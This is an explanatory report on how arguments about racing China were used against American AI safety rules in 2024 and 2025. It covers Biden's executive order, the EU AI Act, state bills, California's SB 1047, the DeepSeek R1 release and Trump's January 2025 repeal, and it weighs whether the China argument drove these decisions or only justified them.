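# How "beat China" arguments were used against AI safety regulation in 2025

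## What is the "beat China" argument, and which AI rules was it used against?

In 2025 many American politicians and technology companies opposed rules on artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that the rules would make the United States lose to China. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made this argument when he announced a hearing for 8 May 2025 titled "Winning the AI Race". The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) quotes him as saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". On the day of the hearing, Jordan Crenshaw, who speaks on technology for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, replied "Senator Cruz is right" in the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI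 Regulation* (2025).

The sentence assumes the race frame, the view that AI development is a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. The China argument uses the race frame to oppose a rule, on the grounds that the rule slows American developers and so China wins. Many people accept the race frame and still want rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Joe Biden's farewell address of January 2025, in which he insisted that America and not China must lead in AI, but also warned of new threats "unless safeguards are in place". At Cruz's hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

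### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the China argument runs like this:

1. Leadership in AI will decide which country holds the most power.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Safety rules slow American developers more than Chinese ones.
4. So the United States should drop the rules.

Step 1 is a forecast. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz says that the winner's values "are going to be reflected in AI" and that a Chinese victory would turn the technology into a tool of surveillance. The relevant evidence is partly about whether earlier technological leads turned into military or economic power, and partly about whether a lead in AI lasts long enough for somebody to use it. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University and a critic of the argument, thinks AI leads do not last.

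Step 2 is easier to check, at least for a given month, using test scores, computing capacity and investment. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on a leaderboard ranked by users' votes. Those figures only run to early 2025, and the same article says the United States has roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity. The shrinking lead is also in tension with step 1, because if a rival can close most of a gap in thirteen months, any lead America gains by dropping a rule may be gone within a year. Someone who believes in the race can answer that even a short lead would be decisive if it came at the right moment, for example just as AI systems began to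 speed up AI research. The argument therefore depends heavily on how long a lead must last to matter, which a leaderboard doesn't measure.

Step 3 is a comparison, and people usually argue only half of it. Supporting it requires estimates of how much money and staff a rule takes up at American developers and how many months it delays them, along with the same figures for China. Since 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services to go through security assessments and file their algorithms with the state. Abiri reports that Baidu, a Chinese search company, held back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it, but that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. Release dates and compliance budgets from both countries would help make the comparison.

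Step 4 is a judgement about what to give up. Someone can accept the earlier steps and still think that a rule prevents enough harm to justify the lost speed, or that the country could gain speed in ways that give up less, such as building power plants. The strength of the argument therefore depends a lot on which rule it is used against and how large a risk that rule reduces. Abiri describes the other side as holding that a month gained in the race always protects the country better than oversight could by making AI less risky. Hardly any politician has made so strong a claim. Cruz objected to European-style rules, so his objection might not apply to a lighter rule.

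### The rules at stake in January 2025

In this report, "AI safety regulation" means binding rules that require AI developers to test, disclose, report or limit the risks of their systems. At the start of 2025, the United States had very few such rules at the federal level. The main one was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

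Developers had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The reporting section did not require developers to get a licence or let the government stop a release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the annotated US Code at CounselStack.

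The "European-style" rules in Cruz's sentence are those of the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. According to the European Commission, the Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires risk assessment, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. It requires disclosure when people are talking to a chatbot, and sets no rules for most other systems. Providers of general-purpose models must document how the models work, publish a summary of the training content and respect copyright. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

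Little of the Act applied in January 2025. The bans took effect that February and the duties for general-purpose models in August, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. But the Act covers any company that puts a system on the European market, wherever the company is based, so American developers had reason to care about it. American politicians could not repeal it, but they could refuse to copy it and press the Europeans to soften it. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the Act exempts systems built exclusively for military or national security purposes, as well as research and development before release. This matters for step 1, because anyone who fears a Chinese lead in weapons has to explain how the Act would cause one despite the military exemption.

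AI rules grew fastest in the states. *2024 State Summary on AI* (2024), from the software industry association BSA, counted 191 state bills on AI in 2023 and 693 in 2024, of which 113 became law. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists 635 bills and 99 laws for 2024, so the totals depend on what is counted as an AI bill. By either count, the number of bills more than tripled in a year. By the end of March 2025, more than 781 bills were pending, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025).

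Totals like these appear in nearly every complaint about state regulation, and they can mislead. By BSA's count, 71 of the laws enacted in 2024, well over half, dealt with deepfakes, meaning faked images, audio or video of real people. Others protected singers' voices or told state agencies how to use AI. Such laws have little to do with how fast a laboratory can train its next model. Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 went further, and requires risk assessments and transparency for AI used in fields such as hiring, health care and housing. The state measure closest to the China argument's target was California's SB 1047, which would have regulated the largest models directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, though its supporters could try again.

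### Why companies wanted one national rule

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes it as Congress overriding state laws with national standards. Congress can also preempt state laws without setting any standard, which leaves a gap in their place. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have done this by barring states from enforcing their AI laws for up to ten years.

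The business case for preemption starts from the "patchwork", the industry's word for differing AI laws across the fifty states. If a company sells one hiring tool nationwide and three states each require a different kind of audit, it can build three versions or one that satisfies all three states. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber of Commerce, says that the most restrictive state in effect sets the rules for national businesses. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) objects on democratic grounds that a liberal or a conservative legislature could decide what chatbots tell people in other states about abortion or race. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, summarises the remaining reasons as lower compliance costs for small firms, clearer law, and fewer obstacles for American companies competing abroad.

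Nearly all of the case for the moratorium does not depend on China. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) gives the rationale as consistency, avoiding legal fragmentation and giving Congress more time. The "beat China" argument adds that fragmented law slows the industry, and that a slower industry loses its lead. OpenAI made this connection in March 2025 when it asked for preemption of state laws that risked "undermining America's leadership position", as quoted by Bloomberg Government.

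Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, play down the burden of a patchwork of state laws. They point out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local rules, and that the large AI companies already comply with European laws more onerous than anything an American state has passed. The Carnegie Endowment's history of earlier technologies is less dismissive. It finds that diverging state laws have not usually been enough to justify preemption unless the industry forms a truly national market in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) seems to meet that condition, because its developer trains it once and sells it everywhere, while a school district's use of face recognition does not. The case for a national rule is therefore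 much stronger for the handful of laws aimed at developers than for the hundreds of other bills included in the totals.

### Driver or justification

An argument could be widespread in 2025 without changing anything. A consideration is a driver of a decision if the decision would probably have been different without it. It is a justification if people publicly gave it as a reason for a decision they would probably have made anyway.

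Two senators could vote against the same AI bill and give the same speech about China for different reasons. The first has voted against every new burden on business for twenty years and would have opposed the bill anyway, so he uses China only to justify his vote. The second has usually supported technology regulation and was going to vote for the bill until a briefing on Chinese models changed her mind. A transcript of their speeches would not show this difference.

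In real cases, motives are often mixed. Sanders and Schneier attribute the push for a moratorium to "conservative ideology, cash, and China", and call the China argument "handy" for companies that also hope for subsidies. If ideology and money were enough by themselves, China was a justification rather than a cause, even for people who sincerely feared it. But a lobbyist who doesn't believe the argument may still use it to win over a senator who does, in which case it caused the outcome without motivating the lobbyist. An explanation should therefore focus on the decision, and above all on the votes or officials that determined it.

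Nobody can observe how officials would have acted in 2025 without China, so the evidence that China influenced them has to be indirect. The simplest evidence is timing. News of Chinese progress may have influenced an official who changed position soon afterward, but it can't explain a position he already held. Timing is better at ruling out causes than at proving them, because many other things happen in the same month.

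Industry's demand for federal preemption may predate the argument about China. Companies had pushed for years for federal preemption of state privacy laws, hoping for a single standard "more favorable to industry interests", according to MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws*. When an industry asks for the same remedy in one field after another and changes only the stated reason, that reason probably didn't prompt the request. The China argument may still explain why the request succeeded this time, if legislators who had been unmoved by compliance costs took China seriously.

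How people behave in other situations shows whether they act on a belief when doing so hurts their interests. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* notes that the advertising industry spent years calling for a federal privacy law, then opposed an actual bill because its limits on data collection would have hurt targeted advertising. By the same test, a company that says the United States must stay ahead of China no matter what should also support measures that hold back Chinese rivals, including those that reduce its own sales.

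Finally, the United Kingdom and the EU also pulled back from AI rules in 2025, although neither had much prospect of beating China to the most advanced systems. Something they shared with Washington, such as worry about growth or lobbying by the same few companies, may therefore explain more of the retreat than the contest with China does. The comparison is imperfect because the American government was urging both to deregulate, so Washington's fear of China could have influenced them indirectly.

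## Where did the argument come from before DeepSeek?

By the time the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Americans had been talking about an AI race with China for more than seven years. For most of that period, the people who raised the subject wanted the government to do more, including funding research, awarding military contracts and limiting what American firms could sell to China. Using China as a reason against regulation was secondary at first. It began in a dispute over Facebook, and its first big test on AI safety came only in 2024, when California's legislature passed a bill on frontier models.

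### China's 2017 plan and the American reaction

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), describes AI as "a new focus of international competition". It aimed for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, for some of its technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025, and for the country to be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

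The planners admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Their plan, which alarmed Washington, also put regulation on the same timetable as growth, with the first AI laws and a system for assessing AI security due by 2025.

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and head of a Pentagon advisory board, gave the best-known American reaction. In November 2017 he told a conference at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that he had read the plan and found it "pretty simple". CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), gives his summary for 2025 as "they will be better than us". The State Council had promised only to lead in some technologies. When an audience member asked for a five-year forecast, Schmidt was more cautious.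 He thought the two countries might be level by then, and found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States. Defense One put the bolder claim in its headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), although the article also reports that he disliked the term "arms race".

Schmidt compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led to the creation of NASA. He asked for a national AI strategy, more money for basic research and visas for gifted foreigners, including Iranians. He criticised the Trump administration's budget for cutting research. None of these proposals was for lighter regulation, and he said he would rather see America become "more like us" than adopt Chinese policies.

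Other Americans were less alarmed by the plan. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the state set any targets, and the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion". If companies were doing most of the AI development, the dates in a government plan were a poor guide to when China would catch up.

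Alarm about China was useful to people who wanted public money. Fortune (2020) described Schmidt and several politicians as apparently stoking fears of China to create urgency about federal AI funding, and noted that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups and still held a large stake in Alphabet. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell software to the military, also cited China when they pushed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, and the department's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These financial interests don't show that the warnings were wrong, but the argument had already helped to raise money, so it was an obvious one to try on other problems.

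### Zuckerberg's notes

In April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a research firm that had worked for the Trump campaign and had harvested information from 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what legislation might help. According to Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points*, Zuckerberg answered that companies should obtain "special consent" for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that Americans still had to be free to innovate in those areas, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He accepted a rule but used China to argue that it should not be too strict.

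Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing went further. He left them open on the table during a break, and an Associated Press photographer took a picture. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quoted them: "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies". The threat of a breakup was real. At the same hearing, Senator Dan Sullivan said Congress's instinct with powerful companies was to "either regulate or break up", Fortune (2018) reported.

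Breaking up Facebook would have been a competition law matter with little connection to AI safety. The notes therefore show that Facebook was preparing to use the China argument against whatever Congress might do to it. Transformer concludes that technology companies began using the race with China to head off oversight in this period. Quartz, writing at the time, called this only a possible motive, and Facebook had not replied to its questions. Zuckerberg also did not argue that every rule would help China. His prepared testimony, in the hearing record published by the U.S. Congress, supports the Honest Ads Act, a bill to make online political advertising more transparent.

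His example was weak support for his case. Quartz pointed out that China had three billion-dollar companies specialising in face recognition while the United States had none, and put this down largely to the Chinese government, which backed the companies and used their products for surveillance. Excusing American companies from asking for consent would not have given them a customer like that.

Abiri, who criticizes the argument, dates its spread among policymakers to 2022 and after, but acknowledges that platform companies had cited competitive necessity to oppose regulation earlier. After 2018, AI itself became something governments might regulate.

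### A commission that asked for spending and controls

Between these two periods, the most influential American document on the AI race with China recommended a larger role for government. This was the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), published on 1 March 2021. Congress had set up the commission, and Schmidt chaired it.

Much of the report was about money. VentureBeat reported that the commissioners envisaged hundreds of billions of dollars of federal spending on AI in the coming years and wanted the country to stay "two generations ahead" of China in chip manufacturing, with the help of a large tax credit. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021) welcomed the proposed $35 billion in extra support for the association's members. The commission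 also wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI.

NSCAI's other recommendations restricted business. It called for export controls on key chipmaking equipment, and wanted investors from rival countries to disclose more of their deals in sensitive technologies to the committee that screens foreign investment. *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters story in The Financial Express, reports that the commissioners hoped to agree with Japan and the Netherlands on "presumptive denial", a policy of refusing export licences unless there is a special reason to grant them. Such a policy costs American equipment makers like Applied Materials and Lam Research sales in China.

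In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the policy to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission. By the previous section's test, China looks like a driver of this decision to regulate, because Washington would otherwise have had little reason to stop American companies from selling to one of their largest markets.

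### What senators and witnesses said in 2023 and 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Congress began to discuss rules for AI itself. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, while Democrats had the majority. The hearings covered general principles, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of former insiders. Leach analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses.

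She first listed each witness's affiliation and the interest he or she represented. Then she carried out a thematic analysis, marking statements, usually about three lines long, and grouping them by the idea they expressed. As she worked, she kept notes on what shared understandings of AI arose in the hearings, and she found three. Witnesses and senators treated AI as a source of tremendous benefits, as unstoppable, and as a national project. She calls this last theme "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests.

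Leach argues that industry witnesses laid out the nationalist theme and senators then took it up. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the subcommittee that it had to balance concerns about national security and abuse of the technology against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values, and wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company Deep Media, warned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place".

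Gupta thought that a state-driven approach harms the public and that America should avoid copying it, which is close to the reverse of the usual argument that China will win because it is less restrained. Coons was talking about values more than speed. Dally came nearest to claiming that rules could make America lose its lead, but he also asked for a balance. In the passages that Leach quotes under this theme, nobody says that a particular safety rule would let China win. The theme of inevitability seems to have worked against strict rules more directly. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, dismissed a pause in AI development because he did not think it would happen, and he compared the industry to a gold rush.

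The study is limited as evidence of what moved senators. Leach selects representative quotations and does not report how often each theme occurred, so a reader can't tell how much of the testimony was about AI nationalism. She was also looking for industry-dominated framings of the public interest, which makes it less surprising that she found some. And she counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, although the paper lists 21 witnesses, including prominent advocates of regulation such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The study is most useful as a record of how people talked. In 2023, Altman could still go before this subcommittee and propose a federal agency to license the most capable models.

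### The AGI version of 2024

Most earlier talk of a race was about many separate gains in business and war. In 2024 several widely read essays described a race to a single goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the underlying view the "dominance doctrine". In this view, once AI systems can do most or all of the research needed to improve AI, progress stops depending on human researchers, and whoever gets there first pulls further ahead every month. The leader uses its systems to develop weapons and defences, and can eventually disarm its rivals with few resources and little risk to itself. If this is right, a lead of a few months could permanently settle who holds power.

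Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power, with looser permitting rules to speed up power plant construction. But he wanted laboratories to guard their research and model weights far more closely against Chinese spies, and he expected the government to run the last stage of development as a national project. Once America was clearly winning, it would offer China a deal. As Amadori and colleagues quote him, China would get a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for "a regime of nonproliferation, safety norms" and some stability.

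Altman made his version of the argument in the Washington Post in July 2024, under the title "Who will control the future of AI?" He described a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future for the technology, and called for four things: better security against theft at laboratories and data centres, many more data centres and power plants, a clear US policy on AI exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions to set norms for safe development. He suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model for these institutions, and said that creating them would mean talking to China.

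In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Transformer reports that he credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research institute. A coalition of democracies would scale up its own AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It would then draw more countries to its side, using its military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and democracies had the upper hand.

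All three authors accepted the race frame and wanted the state more involved, but none of them proposed to win by dropping safety tests. Their premise can still seriously weaken the case for a safety rule, because if months are decisive, even a one-month delay matters a great deal. The same premise also makes some rules look essential. A laboratory that lets China copy its model has lost its lead, so security requirements can be worth a delay. Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine assumes the winner could control what it had built. Someone who doubts this has no reason to think that a country becomes safer by arriving first.

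### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the figure in Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model against theft, keep the ability to shut it down, and test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", which included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state attorney general could have sued them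 for violations.

SB 1047 went well beyond the reporting duties in Biden's order. Transformer describes it as the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI companies, led much of the opposition to SB 1047. Marc Andreessen, one of its founders, had written in a 2023 essay that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance. The firm paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members. According to Transformer, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents were therefore using the China argument against a specific safety bill months before DeepSeek was well known outside the field.

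OpenAI made a related argument in August, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that rules for frontier models had implications for national security and so should be left to the federal government. Companies would ask Washington for this in 2025. Opponents also made arguments unrelated to China. They said the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their models, discourage the release of open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, and push companies out of the state.

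The worry about open models could support a serious version of the China claim. If American companies stopped publishing their weights for fear of lawsuits, start-ups and researchers around the world might build on Chinese models instead. To make this case, an opponent would have to show that the duties were heavy enough to deter a company that had just spent $100 million on training, and the slogan on the website included no argument for that.

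Wiener replied that the bill asked the largest developers to carry out safety tests they had already publicly promised. Leaving the state would not exempt them, because the law would apply to any company doing business in California. He answered the national security objection by arguing that testing whether a model could help with weapons, and securing it against theft, made the country safer. His supporters with a defence background included Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who had led Project Maven, the military AI programme that Schmidt had praised in his 2017 talk. After winning several amendments, Anthropic wrote to the governor in August that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Less than two months later, its chief executive published his plan for keeping democracies ahead of China, so he evidently did not think a law like this would put China ahead.

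Both houses passed the bill at the end of August. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and his main objection was to the threshold. He wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller and more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions. He worried about holding back innovation, and mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

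Newsom's veto message does not mention China. He also rejected one argument of the national-security camp, writing that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's implications for national security. A governor may leave some of his reasons out of a public veto message, but Newsom had little cause to hide this one. Concern about China was respectable in both parties, and mentioning it would have helped him defend the veto to voters who wanted the bill. The reasons he gave, together with opposition from the state's largest industry and from prominent California Democrats in Congress such as Nancy Pelosi, are enough to explain the veto. If the website's warning about China had any effect, it probably added to the general pressure. Newsom had not turned against all AI rules, since he signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills that month.

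### What was in place by December 2024

By then, both parties in Washington saw AI as a race with China. In November 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In January 2025, Axios reporters, quoted by Transformer, wrote that every background conversation they had had with Biden's top officials "came back to China". Biden's officials had concluded that America should restrict chip exports, which they did while keeping their reporting rules for American developers.

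Republicans had already decided to get rid of these reporting rules. The party's July 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The passage did not mention China. Trump kept the promise by revoking the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

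## What did DeepSeek change, and why was it compared to Sputnik and the Manhattan Project?

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, according to Bernama's *Trump Says Chinese AI App DeepSeek Should Be 'A Wakeup Call'* (2025). On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model about four months earlier with o1. The Hill reported DeepSeek's claim that R1 performed on par with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek also published R1's weights under a licence that let anyone run, alter or sell the model.

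DeepSeek described its training method in a paper. The company started with V3, a general model it had released in December 2024, and gave it maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. V3 produced several answers to each problem, and training reinforced what had led to the better ones. A first version trained almost entirely this way reasoned well, but its answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added some curated examples and further rounds of training. Some American laboratories soon copied the published method.

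### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the alarm was about cost, because news reports widely said that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million while American companies were spending billions. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, not from anything it had published about R1. V3's final training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which DeepSeek estimated would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

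DeepSeek stated in the same report that this figure left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated at the end of January that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. In September 2025, DeepSeek put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again for computing only.

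People often compared the rental cost of one successful DeepSeek training run with an American company's whole investment budget. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a fairer comparison in January 2025, when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the company's 2024 model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek's model was still cheaper, but by much less than the headlines suggested, and costs were falling across the industry.

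The efficiency was real, however, and DeepSeek achieved it with restricted hardware. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that V3 and R1 relied on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls.

### The market reaction and the first responses

Markets barely moved when DeepSeek released R1. Over the following week its chatbot climbed to the top of Apple's App Store, and on Monday 27 January investors sold technology shares. Nvidia fell by about 17% and lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Nolan (2025), in Fortune, put the loss across American stocks at $1 trillion. Investors feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer of them. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day.

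The fall in Nvidia's shares therefore mostly reflected investors' expectations about demand for chips. Cheaper training could increase spending on chips if companies used the savings to train larger models or serve more customers. The fall was not evidence of whether American safety rules were slowing anyone down.

On 24 January Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whose firm had led the opposition to California's SB 1047, praised DeepSeek's R1 model as a gift to the world. Two days later he called it "AI's Sputnik moment" on X.

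Before most people had heard of R1, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the military supplier Scale AI, was urging Trump to compete harder in AI. On 21 January, the day after the inauguration, he took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a letter with a five-point plan, according to Transformer. R1 had been released only the day before, so it is unlikely to have prompted the advertisement. After R1 became famous, Wang called it a wake-up call but said it "doesn't change the strategy", according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. He wanted America to innovate faster and tighten export controls on chips.

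President Trump, too, called R1 a wake-up call for American industry when he spoke to House Republicans in Florida on the evening of the sell-off. But he also used the word "positive" four times in this passage of the White House transcript, arguing that American companies would get the same results for less money. He doubted the reports, saying that "nobody really knows" whether they were true. Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) contrasts him with the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who attacked China. When a reporter later asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, Trump said no and called it "a very good development", as quoted by the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech.

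On 27 January, David Sacks, an investor whom Trump had appointed as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" The next day he told Fox News that America was still ahead. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* quotes him estimating the lead at three to six months.

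Within nine days, prominent Americans had used R1 to argue both for tighter export controls and for lighter regulation, and Trump had presented it as good news. Companies cited DeepSeek when they lobbied the White House that spring, and several governments banned its app from official devices. R1 was most useful as evidence for the second step of the China argument, that China was close behind. That claim had been easier to dispute when Chinese models were little known abroad. R1 was much weaker evidence for the third step, that safety rules slow American developers more than Chinese ones.

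### Biden's order was gone before the shock

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on 20 January, the day R1 came out and a week before the sell-off. DeepSeek is unlikely to have prompted the repeal, because the White House would have had to learn about R1, judge it important and change its plans in less than a day, during the inauguration.

Trump was already planning to repeal Biden's executive order on AI more than a year before DeepSeek released R1. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in December 2023, he promised to cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He had claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary was using AI to censor political speech. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he repeated the pledge for nearly a year.

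The party's July 2024 platform adopted the pledge without mentioning China. Its chapter on trade did raise concerns about China, promising to end the country's favoured trade status, phase out imports of essential goods and stop Chinese purchases of American land and industries (Republican Party, 2024).

The text of the repeal, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also doesn't mention China. It opens with complaints about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", then revokes 78 measures, by the count in the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Biden's AI order is item (ggg), between an order about Covid vaccination and one about sanctions in the West Bank. The White House was revoking Biden's policies in bulk and gave no separate reason for this one.

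Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which did offer a reason. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and requires AI systems to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The order comes closer to the race frame, though it names no rival country. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a placeholder until the administration had a strategy. He told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen their work under Biden's order after Monday's repeal. The repeal was therefore having practical effects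 before investors reacted to DeepSeek.

Official accounts later differed on which order made the revocation. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), a fact sheet on the second order, credits that order, although it also describes Trump as "fulfilling his promise". In his December order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that he had acted under the January order on American leadership to end Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry". But in the formal notice he had to send Congress in March, *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025), he named the bulk order of 20 January. That order included the repeal in a list of complaints about Biden, while the fact sheet and the December order present it as part of a policy on winning at AI. Even if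 the second order was the decisive one, it came four days before the sell-off.

Trump himself gave a different reason for revoking Biden's rules. On 27 January, he told House Republicans that he had done it so that AI companies could "focus on being the best, not just being the most woken". He discussed DeepSeek immediately afterwards but did not connect it to the repeal.

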